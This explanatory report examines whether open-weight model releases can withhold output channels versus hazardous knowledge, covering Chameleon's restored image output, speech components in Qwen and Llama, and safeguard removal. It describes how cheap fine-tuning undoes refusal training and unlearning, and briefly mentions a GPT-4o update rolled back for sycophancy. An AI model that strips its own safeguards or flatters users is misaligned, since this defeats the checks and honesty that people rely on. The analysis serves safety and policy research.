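# Withholding output channels versus withholding hazardous knowledge in open-weight AI models

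## What can be withheld from an open-weight model, and the argument at issue

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A large language model has billions of these numbers, which together determine its output for a given input. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, describes them as capturing what the model has learned. Publishing them is irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show this. After outside evaluators found an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a closed model, excessively sycophantic, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

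Withholding means publishing a model without some of its parameters. Developers have done this to keep back parts that produce images or imitate voices. Hazardous knowledge seems harder to withhold. This means information and skill that would help someone cause mass harm, here mainly by biological or cyber means. One argument is that developers can withhold output channels but not knowledge, because of where each is located in a model.

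### One pass from input to output

Suppose a language model receives the words "The capital of France is". A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The embedding matrix has one row of weights for each vocabulary entry, and the model replaces each token with its row, a list of numbers called a vector. The length of this vector is the model's width.

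The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention weights move information between positions in the text. For each token, they compute how much to take from every earlier token, so the vector at "is" comes to carry information about "capital" and "France". The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on each position separately, expanding the vector, usually to four times its width, and then compressing it again. After the last layer, the output head, a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. The software picks a high-scoring token, ideally "Paris", adds it to the text and runs the whole pass again.

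The backbone is the stack of layers that processes every input, so a question about bread and a question about a pathogen pass through the same matrices.

A model needs extra parts to handle images and sound. *MM-LLMs* (2024), a survey of models that handle several media, divides such a model into five components. An encoder turns an image or a recording into vectors, and an input projector converts those vectors into the kind the backbone uses for text. The backbone processes them, and an output projector and a generator then produce the image or sound. Models that take images only as input don't need the last two. In other designs, the vocabulary includes image tokens as well as words. The output head has rows for these tokens, and a decoder turns the predicted image tokens into pixels. Encoders, projectors, decoders and the output rows for image tokens are interface weights, meaning weights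 that only convert between the backbone and a medium.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on far less data than the original training took. A program runs examples through the model, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can do it. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A small matrix, the router, computes a score for each expert on each token, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion, or about 5%, are active. Experts look like natural units for removal, but removing them leaves much of the model in place, including the attention weights, the embeddings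 and the output head, which all tokens use.

### How much of a model is backbone

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate that the layers of an ordinary model without experts contain about 12 × layers × width² parameters. *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) derives the 12 from the matrices in each layer. Attention uses three matrices to compare and read positions and one to write the result back, each of size width × width, which makes 4 × width². The MLP has one matrix that expands the vector fourfold and one that compresses it back, which makes 8 × width².

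For a model with width 4,096 and 32 layers, that comes to 201 million weights per layer and 6.44 billion for the stack. Kaplan and colleagues trained with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. With the same vocabulary, and an output head separate from the embedding matrix, the generic model divides like this:

| Part | Count | Weights | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 32 × 4 × 4,096² | 2.15 billion | 31% |
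| MLPs | 32 × 8 × 4,096² | 4.29 billion | 63% |
| Embedding matrix | 50,257 × 4,096 | 0.21 billion | 3% |
| Output head | 50,257 × 4,096 | 0.21 billion | 3% |

The backbone makes up about 94% of the model. Output rows for 8,192 image tokens would add 34 million weights, or 0.5%. Complete multimodal systems have more parameters outside the backbone, but most are still in it. *Optimus* (2024), a paper on training such systems, gives the example of Flamingo, whose language-model backbone has 70 billion of its 80 billion parameters.

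A component's size doesn't measure its importance, since a language model can't produce text without its output head, which is a tiny fraction of the whole. The number of weights does show the scale of the search facing someone who wants to delete a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens. They have to find it among more than six billion weights that are labeled by layer and component, such as "layer 14, MLP", but not by subject matter.

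### The argument and who holds it

The first premise is that an output channel has its own weights. An image decoder, for example, only makes images, and the developer knows exactly which file contains it. If the developer leaves that file out of the download, the model cannot produce images, but its text answers stay exactly the same because generating text never uses the decoder.

The second premise is that hazardous knowledge is not stored in separate weights. A model learns it in the same training run as school biology and ordinary programming, and all of it ends up in the backbone. The developer therefore has no separate file to leave out of the release, and deleting backbone weights until the hazardous knowledge was gone would also remove a good deal of harmless ability. If both premises hold, withholding is a workable safeguard for output channels but not for hazardous knowledge.

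The French laboratory Kyutai has acted on the first premise. In July 2025 it published a text-to-speech model that can imitate a speaker from a ten-second sample, but withheld the voice embedding model, which converts the sample into a form the speech model can use. Kyutai said it wanted to prevent abuse and have people's voices cloned only with their consent, so it supplied a library of ready-made voices instead (Kyutai, 2025). The release shows that a developer can sometimes block an output ability by withholding a component that processes input.

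Researchers who try to remove knowledge from models have stated the second premise most plainly. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, write that "the same weights encode legitimate academic competence and potentially dangerous capability". Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, reach a similar view by distinguishing knowledge from capability. A single fact may be stored in one place, but a capability, such as finding a way into a computer system, draws on many pieces of knowledge, often across subjects, and so involves more of the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) adds that removing all the high-school chemistry a model has learned, so that nothing dangerous could follow from it, would probably remove far too much.

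Thinking Machines, the company behind the open-weight model Inkling, does not accept this. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes that a meaningful share of hazardous biology consists of specific findings (protocols, reagents, conditions) that a model learns from particular documents rather than derives by general reasoning. If so, developers could keep those findings out of the model during training without disturbing ordinary use. Thinking Machines calls this an open research question, since a capable model might re-derive knowledge left out of its training, and dangerous technical knowledge may be too hard to separate from ordinary technical knowledge. The proposal also does not refute all of the second premise, because it does not help a developer whose finished model has already been trained on those documents.

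### Two senses of "distributed"

People who defend the second premise often say that knowledge in a neural network is "distributed", a word with two meanings that the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished around 1990. In the weaker sense, a representation is distributed when it extends over many units instead of one. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* sets out this sense, drawing on van Gelder's 1991 paper. In the stronger sense, several contents are superposed, so the same units or weights represent all of them. Van Gelder's dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), treats superposition as the essence of distributed representation.

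Only the stronger sense, in which the hazardous knowledge shares weights with other abilities, is a problem for withholding. If everything a model contains about some toxin sat in ten million weights scattered through all 32 layers, and the model used those weights for nothing else, finding them might take a lot of work. But once someone had the list, a computer could set them to zero in seconds and the rest of the model would run as before. If the same knowledge sat in a thousand weights in a single layer, and the model also needed those weights to read an ordinary chemistry textbook, they would be much easier to find, but nobody could delete them without making the model worse at chemistry.

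Sharing is also a matter of degree, as van Gelder noted, so what matters is how much harmless ability is lost for a given loss of hazardous ability. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives a rough idea of this trade-off. The researchers had three open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answer 1,000 trivia questions, scored each weight by its contribution to factual recall, and pruned the highest-scoring weights. Pruning degraded recall and the generation of harmful responses roughly in proportion. The paper's tentative explanation is that factual recall depends on low-level language circuits that other behaviour also needs. When the researchers instead pruned the weights most responsible for harmful responses, the trade-off was much better.

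This is decent but indirect evidence for sharing. Results on trivia may not carry over to virology, and a different way of scoring weights might separate the two kinds of knowledge more cleanly. The success with harmful responses doesn't refute the second premise, because it removed the mechanism for producing a harmful answer, which may not be the same as the knowledge that the answer draws on.

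MoE models show a similar pattern at the coarser level of experts. Jin and colleagues observe that selecting experts only by how often hazardous text activates them tends to pick general-purpose experts that are active on all text. An expert can therefore be separately addressable without specializing in a particular subject.

Even perfectly deleting hazardous knowledge may not remove a capability for good. Barez and colleagues argue that a model may rebuild the capability from harmless knowledge it still has, for example by combining basic programming concepts into a working exploit. In that case, the weights that support the hazardous ability are the same ones that support programming, so even locating them perfectly would not help.

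### Three tests, and why the third decides

Three tests show whether withholding has worked in a given model.

1. Does removing some set of weights end the ability?
2. Does the rest of the model still work?
3. What is the restoration cost, that is, how much data, computation and skill does someone need to bring the ability back?

The first test gives a clear result for an image channel, since a model either produces pictures or does not. To test knowledge, researchers usually rely on an exam such as WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons on which guessing scores 25%. The second test is needed because a model with every weight set to zero would pass the first.

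Developers commonly train models to refuse dangerous requests. A model trained this way gives no hazardous answers and performs well on everything else. This is suppression, in which the ability no longer shows but its basis remains in the published weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with an image from Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" around capabilities that stay intact underneath. Much unlearning, which is further training meant to make a finished model lose chosen knowledge, has the same weakness. According to Barez and colleagues, it tends to mask capabilities without eliminating them, and later fine-tuning can bring them back even when the new data is harmless and unrelated.

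Withheld weights are not in the download, so no prompt or small adjustment can uncover them, and anyone who wants the ability has to build a replacement. This is an advantage over suppression, but its size depends on how much of the ability lay in the withheld weights. A release can withhold weights and still make public most of what the ability depends on. For example, a backbone trained to produce images keeps what it learned about images after the decoder is removed, so the replacement may only need to be a new interface. Outsiders restored the withheld image output of Meta's Chameleon model this way.

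Only the third test detects these differences, and it is the one that matters for open-weight models. The provider of a closed model can watch for misuse, patch a weakness or withdraw the model, but can do none of this once the weights are on someone else's computer. People can try to remove the safeguards unobserved and as often as they like, and the first to succeed can share the modified copy with everyone else. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can at best make the work sufficiently laborious.

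Removing these safeguards has so far taken little effort. By their account, attackers have consistently undone the leading fine-tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of steps (weight updates) of adversarial fine-tuning. Independent testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. Even if a model resists for thousands of steps, an attacker may need only minutes of computing and tens of dollars. Whether that deters anyone depends on who is trying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors.

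Restoring a withheld capability takes data as well as computation, and the data may turn out to matter more. Rebuilding an image or speech output requires pictures or recordings, which are widely available and legal to own. Rebuilding specialist knowledge of pathogens that a model truly lacks requires specialist texts and enough expertise to choose them, although Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether getting such data is much of an obstacle. If it is, the usual argument is partly backwards about difficulty, because an output channel that can be removed cleanly could be easy to restore, while knowledge that is very hard to remove could also be hard to restore once it is truly gone.

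## Chameleon: an image output withheld and restored

On 18 June 2024, Meta published the weights of Chameleon, a family of models that could read and generate any mixture of text and images. The public version reads both but generates only text. By the following month, researchers in Shanghai had restored image output in the smaller model with about half an hour of training, and they called their version Anole.

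Meta disabled image output in the finished Chameleon model and left nearly everything else in place, so the case is close to a direct test of the premise that an output channel has its own weights.

### One vocabulary for words and pictures

Chameleon uses one backbone to predict the next token, whether text or image, from a shared vocabulary, as Chern, Su and colleagues explain in *ANOLE* (2024). It has no separate image generator.

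An image tokenizer, a small network with three parts, does the conversion. The encoder reduces a picture to a grid of vectors. Each vector is then replaced by the number of the nearest entry in the codebook, a fixed list of vectors, and these numbers are the image's tokens. The decoder reverses the process. According to *Chameleon*, the model's documentation on Hugging Face, the codebook has 8,192 entries and each image takes up 1,024 tokens. In a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, each token covers a patch of roughly 16 by 16. Image tokens make up an eighth of the full vocabulary of 65,536 entries.

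Suppose someone asks for an image of a dog on a beach. The backbone predicts 1,024 image tokens one at a time, each based on the request and all the tokens before it. The dog's position, the horizon line and the color of the sand all depend on those predictions. The decoder never receives the request and only renders the finished tokens as an image.

### What Meta released and what it held back

Meta (2024) announced that it was releasing "key components" of its Chameleon models with 7 and 34 billion parameters. The released models had been tuned for safety and accepted mixed input but produced only text. The company wrote, "At this time, we are not releasing the Chameleon image generation model." It said that it had taken steps to develop the models responsibly but recognized that risks remained, without specifying them. It hoped the release would encourage other researchers to design new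 ways of detecting and mitigating these risks.

Chameleon has no separate image generator that Meta could keep on its own servers, though the phrase "image generation model" suggests one. The backbone that writes the text also predicts the image tokens. It is harder to establish what Meta left out of the release. Its code repository, which Ecosyste.ms' *chameleon* reproduces, contained software for running the model, a viewer for mixed text and images, and a set of evaluation prompts. People could download the weights after requesting access.

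The best evidence about the weights comes from outside Meta. *Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models*, a 2025 blog post by Hu, Ma and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes what members of the Anole team saw when they inspected the public model. The model could describe pictures well, so the encoder and the backbone evidently worked. But the rows for image tokens in the output head had abnormal values, as if someone had added noise to them. This is the team's interpretation of the numbers, and Meta's announcement does not mention the output head. If the interpretation is right, the original values are missing from the public file, or at least badly damaged, and anyone who wants image output has to train new ones. That amounts to withholding those weights, even though the file still has numbers in their place.

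The download very probably included the decoder. Chern and colleagues trained no decoder of their own and describe their model as needing no extra image generator, yet Anole produces finished pictures. The size of the image-tokenizer file also suggests that the decoder was included. In Hugging Face's *meta-chameleon-7b*, a copy of the download that a user posted, this file is 281 MB and stores each weight in four bytes, so it holds about 70 million weights. Based on the layer sizes in the documentation and the usual layout for such a network, the encoder and codebook would have about 29 million weights and the decoder about 39 million. Together they would have about 68 million, close to the file's total, while the encoder and codebook alone would account for less than half of it.

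Hugging Face's documentation nevertheless describes the image generation module as unreleased. This discrepancy can be explained by Meta's distribution of the model in more than one form. The model card that Meta (2024) posted on Hugging Face gives the smaller model 7.04 billion parameters, of which the backbone, embedding matrix and output head account for 7.01 billion. The remaining 30 million or so would be enough for the encoder and codebook, but not for the decoder as well. The version on Hugging Face therefore probably lacked the decoder that the direct download included.

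| Part of the 7B model | Weights | Used to read images | Used to make images | In the public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and codebook | about 29 million | Yes | Codebook only | Yes |
| Embedding rows for image tokens | 34 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backbone | 6.48 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output rows for image tokens | 34 million | No | Yes | Apparently scrambled |
| Decoder | about 39 million | No | Yes | Very probably, in the direct download |

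The output rows and the decoder are the only parts not needed to read pictures and write text, so Meta could have removed both without losing any ability it meant to publish. It seems to have disabled the output rows but left the decoder in place in at least one version.

Meta's *Chameleon Research License* (2024) added a legal safeguard by limiting the model to noncommercial research and forbidding users to "enable functionality disabled by Meta". Meta repeated the ban in its acceptable use policy. On its face, the clause covers restoring image output, but it does not technically prevent someone who already has the weights from doing so.

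### Half a percent of the weights

Chern and colleagues trained only the output head's weights for image tokens and froze the rest of the model. In the 7B model, which has a width of 4,096, the 8,192 image tokens account for 8,192 × 4,096 = 33,554,432 weights, or 0.48% of the model's 7.04 billion. This count is consistent with the team's own figure of fewer than 40 million.

The training data was 5,859 images from an art subset of LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images. At 1,024 tokens each, they came to about 6 million image tokens. Training took around 30 minutes on eight Nvidia A100s, data-center processors introduced in 2020, or about four processor-hours.

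The resulting model produced recognizable pictures of a steaming coffee beside a croissant, a Tokyo street at night and dinosaurs walking through Times Square. It could also mix text and pictures in one answer, such as an illustrated recipe for eggs. Chern and colleagues judged quality by looking at examples and reported no benchmark scores, so their paper shows that the ability came back but gives little idea of how fully. They also warned that they had not trained the restored image output to be safe, and it lacked any precautions Meta might have built into an official image release.

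A second team, the Align-Anything project based at Peking University, also got the 7B model to generate images by training its output head on LAION art images. Align-Anything's *Chameleon Plus Fine-Tuning Pipeline* says in one place that the training used a subset of 4,600 images and in another that it used the full collection. The team then trained this model further on examples that mix text and images. On 500 test prompts judged by GPT-4o, the resulting model beat Anole 240 times, lost 175 times and tied 85 times, a win rate of 57.8% excluding ties.

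The same group later tried to improve the pictures with preference training, which adjusts a model toward outputs that people rate more highly. *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that this raised the 7B model's score on ImageReward, an automatic measure of how much people would like a picture, from −0.80 to −0.44. The paper calls the starting model Chameleon-7B, but it must have been a restored copy, since the model Meta released had no image output.

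### Where the ability to compose pictures was

Four processor-hours and a few thousand pictures are far too little to teach a model what camels, cafés and coral reefs look like, so most of that knowledge must already have been in the backbone. Hu and colleagues tested this more directly by training the output head to convergence on only four pictures, all of human faces. The model could then generate camels, dogs, wine glasses and valleys.

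The four pictures contained 4,096 image tokens in total, so even if no token had occurred twice, half of the codebook would never have appeared in the training data. It seems unlikely that the new output rows learned the shape of a camel from this. It is much more likely that the backbone had already learned to compose pictures during its original training, and the new rows only had to translate its vectors into tokens again.

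The quality limits fit the same explanation. Increasing the training set to 30,000 pictures gave Hu and colleagues no noticeable improvement. They then added 100,000 synthetic pictures from JourneyDB, a collection made with the image generator Midjourney. Faces and waterfalls got somewhat better, but the model still ignored parts of its instructions, leaving the pedestrians out of a city street and the guitar out of a musician's hands. It stayed good at some subjects, such as animals, and poor at others, including some that were well represented in the new data. The team concluded that training the output head brings out what the frozen backbone has learned but can hardly add to it.

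With the same method, the larger Chameleon model produced more detailed pictures than the 7B model and scored about 10% higher on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right numbers and colors. The difference therefore probably came from what each backbone had learned.

Going beyond this limit meant training the backbone as well, which was harder. When Hu and colleagues first trained all the weights on the same data, the model produced only stripes. In later attempts the measured error fell sharply, but the pictures became chaotic. They had more success after changing the training objective to compare whole pictures as well as individual tokens, and eventually got the 7B model to just over 0.39 on GenEval. The Chameleon 7B model that Meta had withheld scored about the same, so outsiders had roughly matched the withheld ability on this benchmark.

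*Lumina-mGPT* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) went further than Anole, training on 10 million image-text pairs from the public Chameleon weights. Its 7B model took seven days on 32 A100s, or 5,376 processor-hours, more than a thousand times what Anole used. It scored 0.56 on GenEval, against 0.39 for Chameleon. The compute needed to restore Chameleon's image output therefore depends on the quality someone wants. Recognizable pictures took almost no compute, but producing better pictures than those Meta withheld took the resources of a well-equipped research laboratory.

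Meta's original training of Chameleon did much to reduce these costs. Liu and colleagues chose Chameleon as their starting point because that training had already given it useful representations of images, and they credit this with speeding up their own training significantly. Later work could then build on the restored models. *Thinking with Generated Images* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started from Anole, whose weights were public, so it did not have to repeat the original restoration. It trained Anole to plan a picture in stages or to criticize and redo its first attempt, and reports an improvement from 38% to 57% on complicated prompts with several objects.

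This is a mixed result for the argument about withholding. It supports the premise that an output channel has its own weights in one respect, since researchers could identify exactly which half a percent of the model connected the backbone to image output. Disabling those weights ended image generation, and according to the Anole team, the public model remained strong at writing text and understanding images. But most of what makes image generation difficult was in the other 99.5%, in layers that Meta could not remove without destroying the model it wanted to publish. The interface weights were easy to locate and replace because they held so little of what image generation requires.

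### Whether a stricter release would have held

One reply is that Meta withheld too little. If Meta had left the decoder out of every version of the download, Anole's training would have taught the model to predict image tokens, but users could not have turned those tokens into pictures. Restoring image output would also have required a new decoder.

Withholding the decoder would have made image output harder to restore, though probably not by much. The decoder is a small network of 39 million weights, and a replacement could be trained on ordinary photographs by using the public encoder to turn them into tokens. Meta could have prevented this only by withholding the encoder too, which would have left the model unable to read images. The decoder also contains no knowledge of how to follow a request. Leaving it out is a sensible precaution with no downside for the developer, but most of the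 ability to generate images would remain in the released model.

A better version of the reply is that if Meta had never trained the backbone to predict image tokens, a new output head would have had no hidden ability to bring out. Many models that read images learn to answer only in words, though people can still attach an image generator to them. Liu and colleagues describe several systems that do this by training a language model to steer an existing generator such as Stable Diffusion. The quality of the pictures then depends heavily on the outside generator, so the language model's developer has given away much less. Speech systems may offer a similar advantage when developers build the voice component separately from the language model.

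Chameleon was an experiment in training one model on text and images together, and a backbone that never learned to produce images would have been a different and less interesting model. A developer also has to choose such a design early. By the time Meta decided to withhold image generation, it had already trained the backbone to produce images and could withhold only small parts at the edge of the model.

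Meta's decision is partly defensible because the stakes were low. SDXL, an openly available image generator, scored 0.55 on GenEval in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, well above Chameleon's 0.39. Anyone who wanted to make harmful pictures already had a better tool, and so had little reason to restore Chameleon's image output. The people who did restore it mainly wanted a model that could combine text and images, so their success is weak evidence about how much harm the release made possible. It is good evidence that restoring an output takes little effort when the backbone has already learned to produce it.

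## Speech output: components built apart from the language model

Outsiders restored Chameleon's image output with few resources because its backbone had already learned to compose pictures. In many speech systems, by contrast, a language model writes the answer and a second network turns it into sound. That second network holds most of what the system has learned about pronunciation, rhythm and intonation, so a developer who withholds it should release much less of the ability to produce speech.

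### From a question to a sound wave

Qwen2.5-Omni, an open-weight model released by Alibaba's Qwen team in March 2025, has separate networks for language and speech output. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) calls them the Thinker and the Talker. The Thinker is a language model with encoders for images and sound. The Talker is a second stack of layers that produces audio tokens, numbers that each stand for a short stretch of sound.

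Suppose someone asks aloud what the capital of France is. The audio encoder turns the recording into vectors, one for roughly every 40 milliseconds, and the Thinker generates a written answer token by token. For each token, the Talker receives both the token and the vector that the Thinker computed for it. The Talker starts producing sound before the sentence is complete, and the vector carries information about the tone of what is coming. The Talker also needs the token because the Thinker's vectors reflect what words mean more than how they sound. The vectors for "sofa" and "couch", for example, might be almost the same, so the Talker uses the token to determine which word to pronounce.

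The Talker then predicts audio tokens one after another, much as a language model predicts text. Another network converts them into a mel-spectrogram, a map of how strong the sound is at each pitch over time. This network works in short blocks, so playback can begin before the whole answer is generated. Finally, a network called a vocoder turns the map into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play.

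The Qwen team later loosened the connection between the two networks. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the Talker no longer receives the Thinker's vectors for text, because the tokens carry effectively the same information. It still receives vectors for any sounds and images in the conversation. The change lets other software, such as a safety filter, alter the text before the Talker speaks it.

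Qwen3.5-Omni, from April 2026, keeps the division between the language model and the speech components in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Its Talker represents each moment of sound with several tokens, and a small module predicts the ones that add acoustic detail. A single network then converts the tokens into a waveform without first producing a spectrogram. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives a delay of 235 milliseconds before the first sound for the faster of two versions. Users can also supply a voice sample for the model to imitate.

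The Qwen team offers this model through an API, so it runs on the provider's servers, but the report describes the architecture in some detail. *XBot-Omni* (2026), a November paper on a model for robots, used that architecture for its own Talker. Publishing a design can therefore help others build a replacement even if the developer keeps the speech weights private.

### What the model can do without its Talker

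To publish Qwen2.5-Omni without speech output, the Qwen team could have left out the Talker, the spectrogram network and the vocoder. The Thinker would still have accepted text, images, audio and video. Its written answers would have been the same, because the Thinker generates the text and the Talker only receives its output. The audio encoder would have had to stay, since the model needs it to process spoken questions.

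Outsiders have run Qwen3-Omni without the Talker, its speech component. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) describes running only the Thinker on one Nvidia H200 processor, with spoken questions as input and text as output. A separate setup in the same test ran the Thinker and Talker together to produce speech.

Qwen2.5-Omni's Thinker and Talker aren't perfectly separate, because the team trained them jointly. The Thinker's vectors may contain information about vocal delivery that someone training a replacement Talker could use. The Qwen team did not measure how much this helps, but it probably helps far less than Chameleon's backbone helped people restore its image output.

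Other developers train one model to predict both speech and text tokens, as Chameleon does with images and text. *LLaMA-Omni 2* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls these models "native" and those with separate speech components "modular". Native models typically need enormous amounts of speech data, often millions of hours, and the training may damage their ability with text, but they may develop more human-like expression. A developer who chose a native design and later wanted to withhold speech would have much the same problem as Meta had with Chameleon.

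### Speech weights that Meta did not publish

Meta released the Llama 3.1 language models in July 2024 without the speech components it had built for them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes these components in detail. One network determines how to read text aloud, for instance whether "123" should be "one hundred twenty-three" or "one two three". Another predicts the length, pitch and loudness of each speech sound. An acoustic model and a vocoder then produce the audio.

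Meta said it withheld its image, video and speech models because they were "still under development" and not ready for release. The paper does not present the decision as a safeguard against misuse. The case shows that a developer can easily withhold speech weights, but not whether Meta considered them dangerous.

Meta kept the language model's weights fixed while training the speech components, so it didn't have to remove or scramble anything in the language model before publishing it.

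The public language model did improve the speech. The first two speech networks take vectors from the 16th layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model as input. When the text-reading network was limited to three tokens of lookahead, these vectors raised its accuracy from 73.6% to 90.7%. Listeners also preferred the rhythm and intonation of the version with Llama vectors 60% of the time over a comparable version without them. Anyone who downloads Llama can compute the same vectors, but outsiders lack the trained speech networks and their training data, which included 50,000 hours of studio recordings by professional voice actors.

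In 2023, Meta cited the potential for misuse when it declined to release the model or code for Voicebox, a separate speech generator. Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) describes the model's ability to edit recordings and change their style. The abstract of *Voicebox* reports a word error rate of 1.9%, against 5.9% for the earlier system VALL-E, and a closer match to the voices it imitated. Meta still used Voicebox internally, including to make 25,000 hours of synthetic speech for training Llama 3 to understand spoken input.

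Voicebox was a complete speech model, so withholding it meant withholding everything it could do. Kyutai published a speech model but withheld the voice embedding model needed to imitate new speakers.

### What it cost outsiders to add speech

By September 2024, about two months after the release of Llama 3.1, Fang, Guo and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had added speech to the 8-billion-parameter version without using any of Meta's speech components (*LLaMA-Omni*, 2024). They first trained the language model and a small adapter to respond to spoken questions. Then they froze everything else and trained a new two-layer speech decoder, which turns the language model's vectors into audio tokens.

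The team's next system, LLaMA-Omni 2, used the open Qwen2.5 language models and a stronger speech decoder. The decoder reads three text tokens at a time and produces ten speech tokens, or 0.4 seconds of sound. The table compares the first system with the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-Omni 2.

| | LLaMA-Omni | LLaMA-Omni 2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
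| New speech network | 425 million weights | Started from a language model with 0.5 billion |
| Training examples | 200,000 single exchanges | 200,000 longer dialogues |
| Amount of speech | 418 hours of questions, 1,058 hours of replies | A few thousand hours |
| Hardware | Four Nvidia L40s | Four Nvidia L40s |
| Training time | About 65 hours | Not reported |
| Word error rate in the 2025 test | 5.95% | 3.26% |

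The word error rate compares the text a model wrote with a speech recognizer's transcript of the audio, so a low rate means the speech was intelligible and matched the text. Training LLaMA-Omni took about 260 processor-hours, compared with about four for Anole. But the 260 hours include teaching the model to understand speech, which would be unnecessary if a developer had withheld only the output component.

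These costs are low partly because other developers had already published the difficult parts. For LLaMA-Omni 2, Fang and colleagues took the speech tokenizer, the spectrogram network and the vocoder from CosyVoice 2, an open speech model. They also generated all their training audio with open speech models, so they did not need to hire speakers or collect recordings. Their own training mainly connected a language model to components that could already produce natural-sounding speech.

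When the researchers started the new speech network from random weights, it failed to learn in the short time they allowed, with a word error rate of 80.65%. When they started from a text model but skipped the first stage of speech training, the rate was 10.34%. More time might have improved both results, but the experiment shows how much restoring speech output with little training depends on suitable starting weights.

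Intelligibility depended less on the amount of data. With only 50,000 dialogues, a quarter of the full set, the word error rate was 5.42%. The answers became much less accurate, but the system still pronounced them fairly reliably.

### Expressive speech and particular voices

LLaMA-Omni 2 cannot adjust the emotion or speed of its speech to suit a conversation. The researchers attribute this to their training data, which contained only conventional dialogue, and expect that suitable data would fix it. They also used the same synthetic voice for every response. Their budget was therefore enough for a clear voice that reads answers aloud, but not for everything a good commercial speech system can do.

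Large developers used considerably more data to produce expressive speech. Meta had its studio recordings. The Qwen team trained the Talker in Qwen2.5-Omni on an extensive collection of spoken dialogues, where it learned to vary rhythm, emotion and accent with the context. Two further training stages made the speech more stable and easier for users to control. An outsider starting from scratch would have to find comparable recordings and know how to use them, which could make expressive speech much harder to restore than intelligible speech.

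Current models need very little recorded speech to imitate a particular person, so the need for recordings is no longer the natural barrier it once seemed. Zyphra's *ZONOS3-Mini*, an open model with 0.9 billion parameters that supports 43 languages, takes a reference clip of five to ten seconds. Its published instructions include the step that turns the clip into a description of the speaker, the same kind of component that Kyutai withheld. The main constraint is therefore access to a capable voice-cloning model, which people can now download.

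### When another open component will do

Someone with a text-only model may not need to train anything to add speech, because they can send its written answers to a separate text-to-speech program. Fang and colleagues tested two such combinations, using a commercial speech program, against the original LLaMA-Omni. The combinations had word error rates of 3.78% and 6.77%, compared with 10.82% for LLaMA-Omni in the same test. They did worse when they had to respond quickly, because the speech program worked on a few words at a time and inserted too many pauses. In a small comparison with five listeners, LLaMA-Omni won more often on naturalness. An integrated speech component can therefore improve a live conversation, but it isn't needed to produce a recording.

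By late 2026, many open speech programs were available. Hugging Face's *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026), published on 30 September, ranks open models for multilingual speech and voice cloning, and calls the pace of new releases "incredible". TechNode's *Ant Group open-sources Ming-3.0 speech models with voice design and audio understanding* (2026) reports that the Chinese company released five more models in October for speech synthesis and audio understanding, including tools for designing voices. LimiNode Lab's *Qwen3-TTS Benchmarks* describes running another speech model locally, with voice cloning.

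Bartlett (2026) reports in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers* that the French company Mistral offered no download of Voxtral 3, although it had published the weights of every earlier Voxtral. The newsletter also recommends downloadable alternatives and considers which of them fit on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

Withdrawing a speech model after release does little to reduce this supply. Microsoft released its VibeVoice framework on 25 August 2025, then removed the text-to-speech code from its repository on 5 September after discovering uses inconsistent with the framework's stated purpose. AEmotion Studio's *vibevoice-models* still offers a copy of the weights and the missing code, restored from a community version. Microsoft's original license permits this.

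These alternatives greatly weaken the case for withholding an ordinary speech component. Someone who wants to impersonate a relative on the phone can write a script and use an open voice-cloning model to speak it, so it makes little difference whether a new language model comes with its own Talker. Withholding a component protects people only as far as it is better than what is already available. Voicebox probably had a larger advantage in 2023 than a typical speech model would have now.

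Withholding speech output could still be worthwhile for a developer whose system is much more convincing, or much better at sustaining a live conversation, than any open one. The open alternatives exist only because other developers chose to publish them. If several leading developers withheld their best speech models, people seeking a substitute would have to use older ones or find the data and expertise to train their own.

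## Editing single facts: what localization experiments found

Meta and the Qwen team knew which of their weights produced pictures or speech because they had built those parts for that purpose. Developers don't build a part of a language model to hold a particular fact, such as the location of the Space Needle. Training puts the fact somewhere in the backbone, and a developer who wants to delete it has to discover afterwards which parameters carry it. This is found localization. Most of the detailed experiments on it use short, harmless facts about landmarks, athletes and scientists.

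### Tracing one fact through the layers

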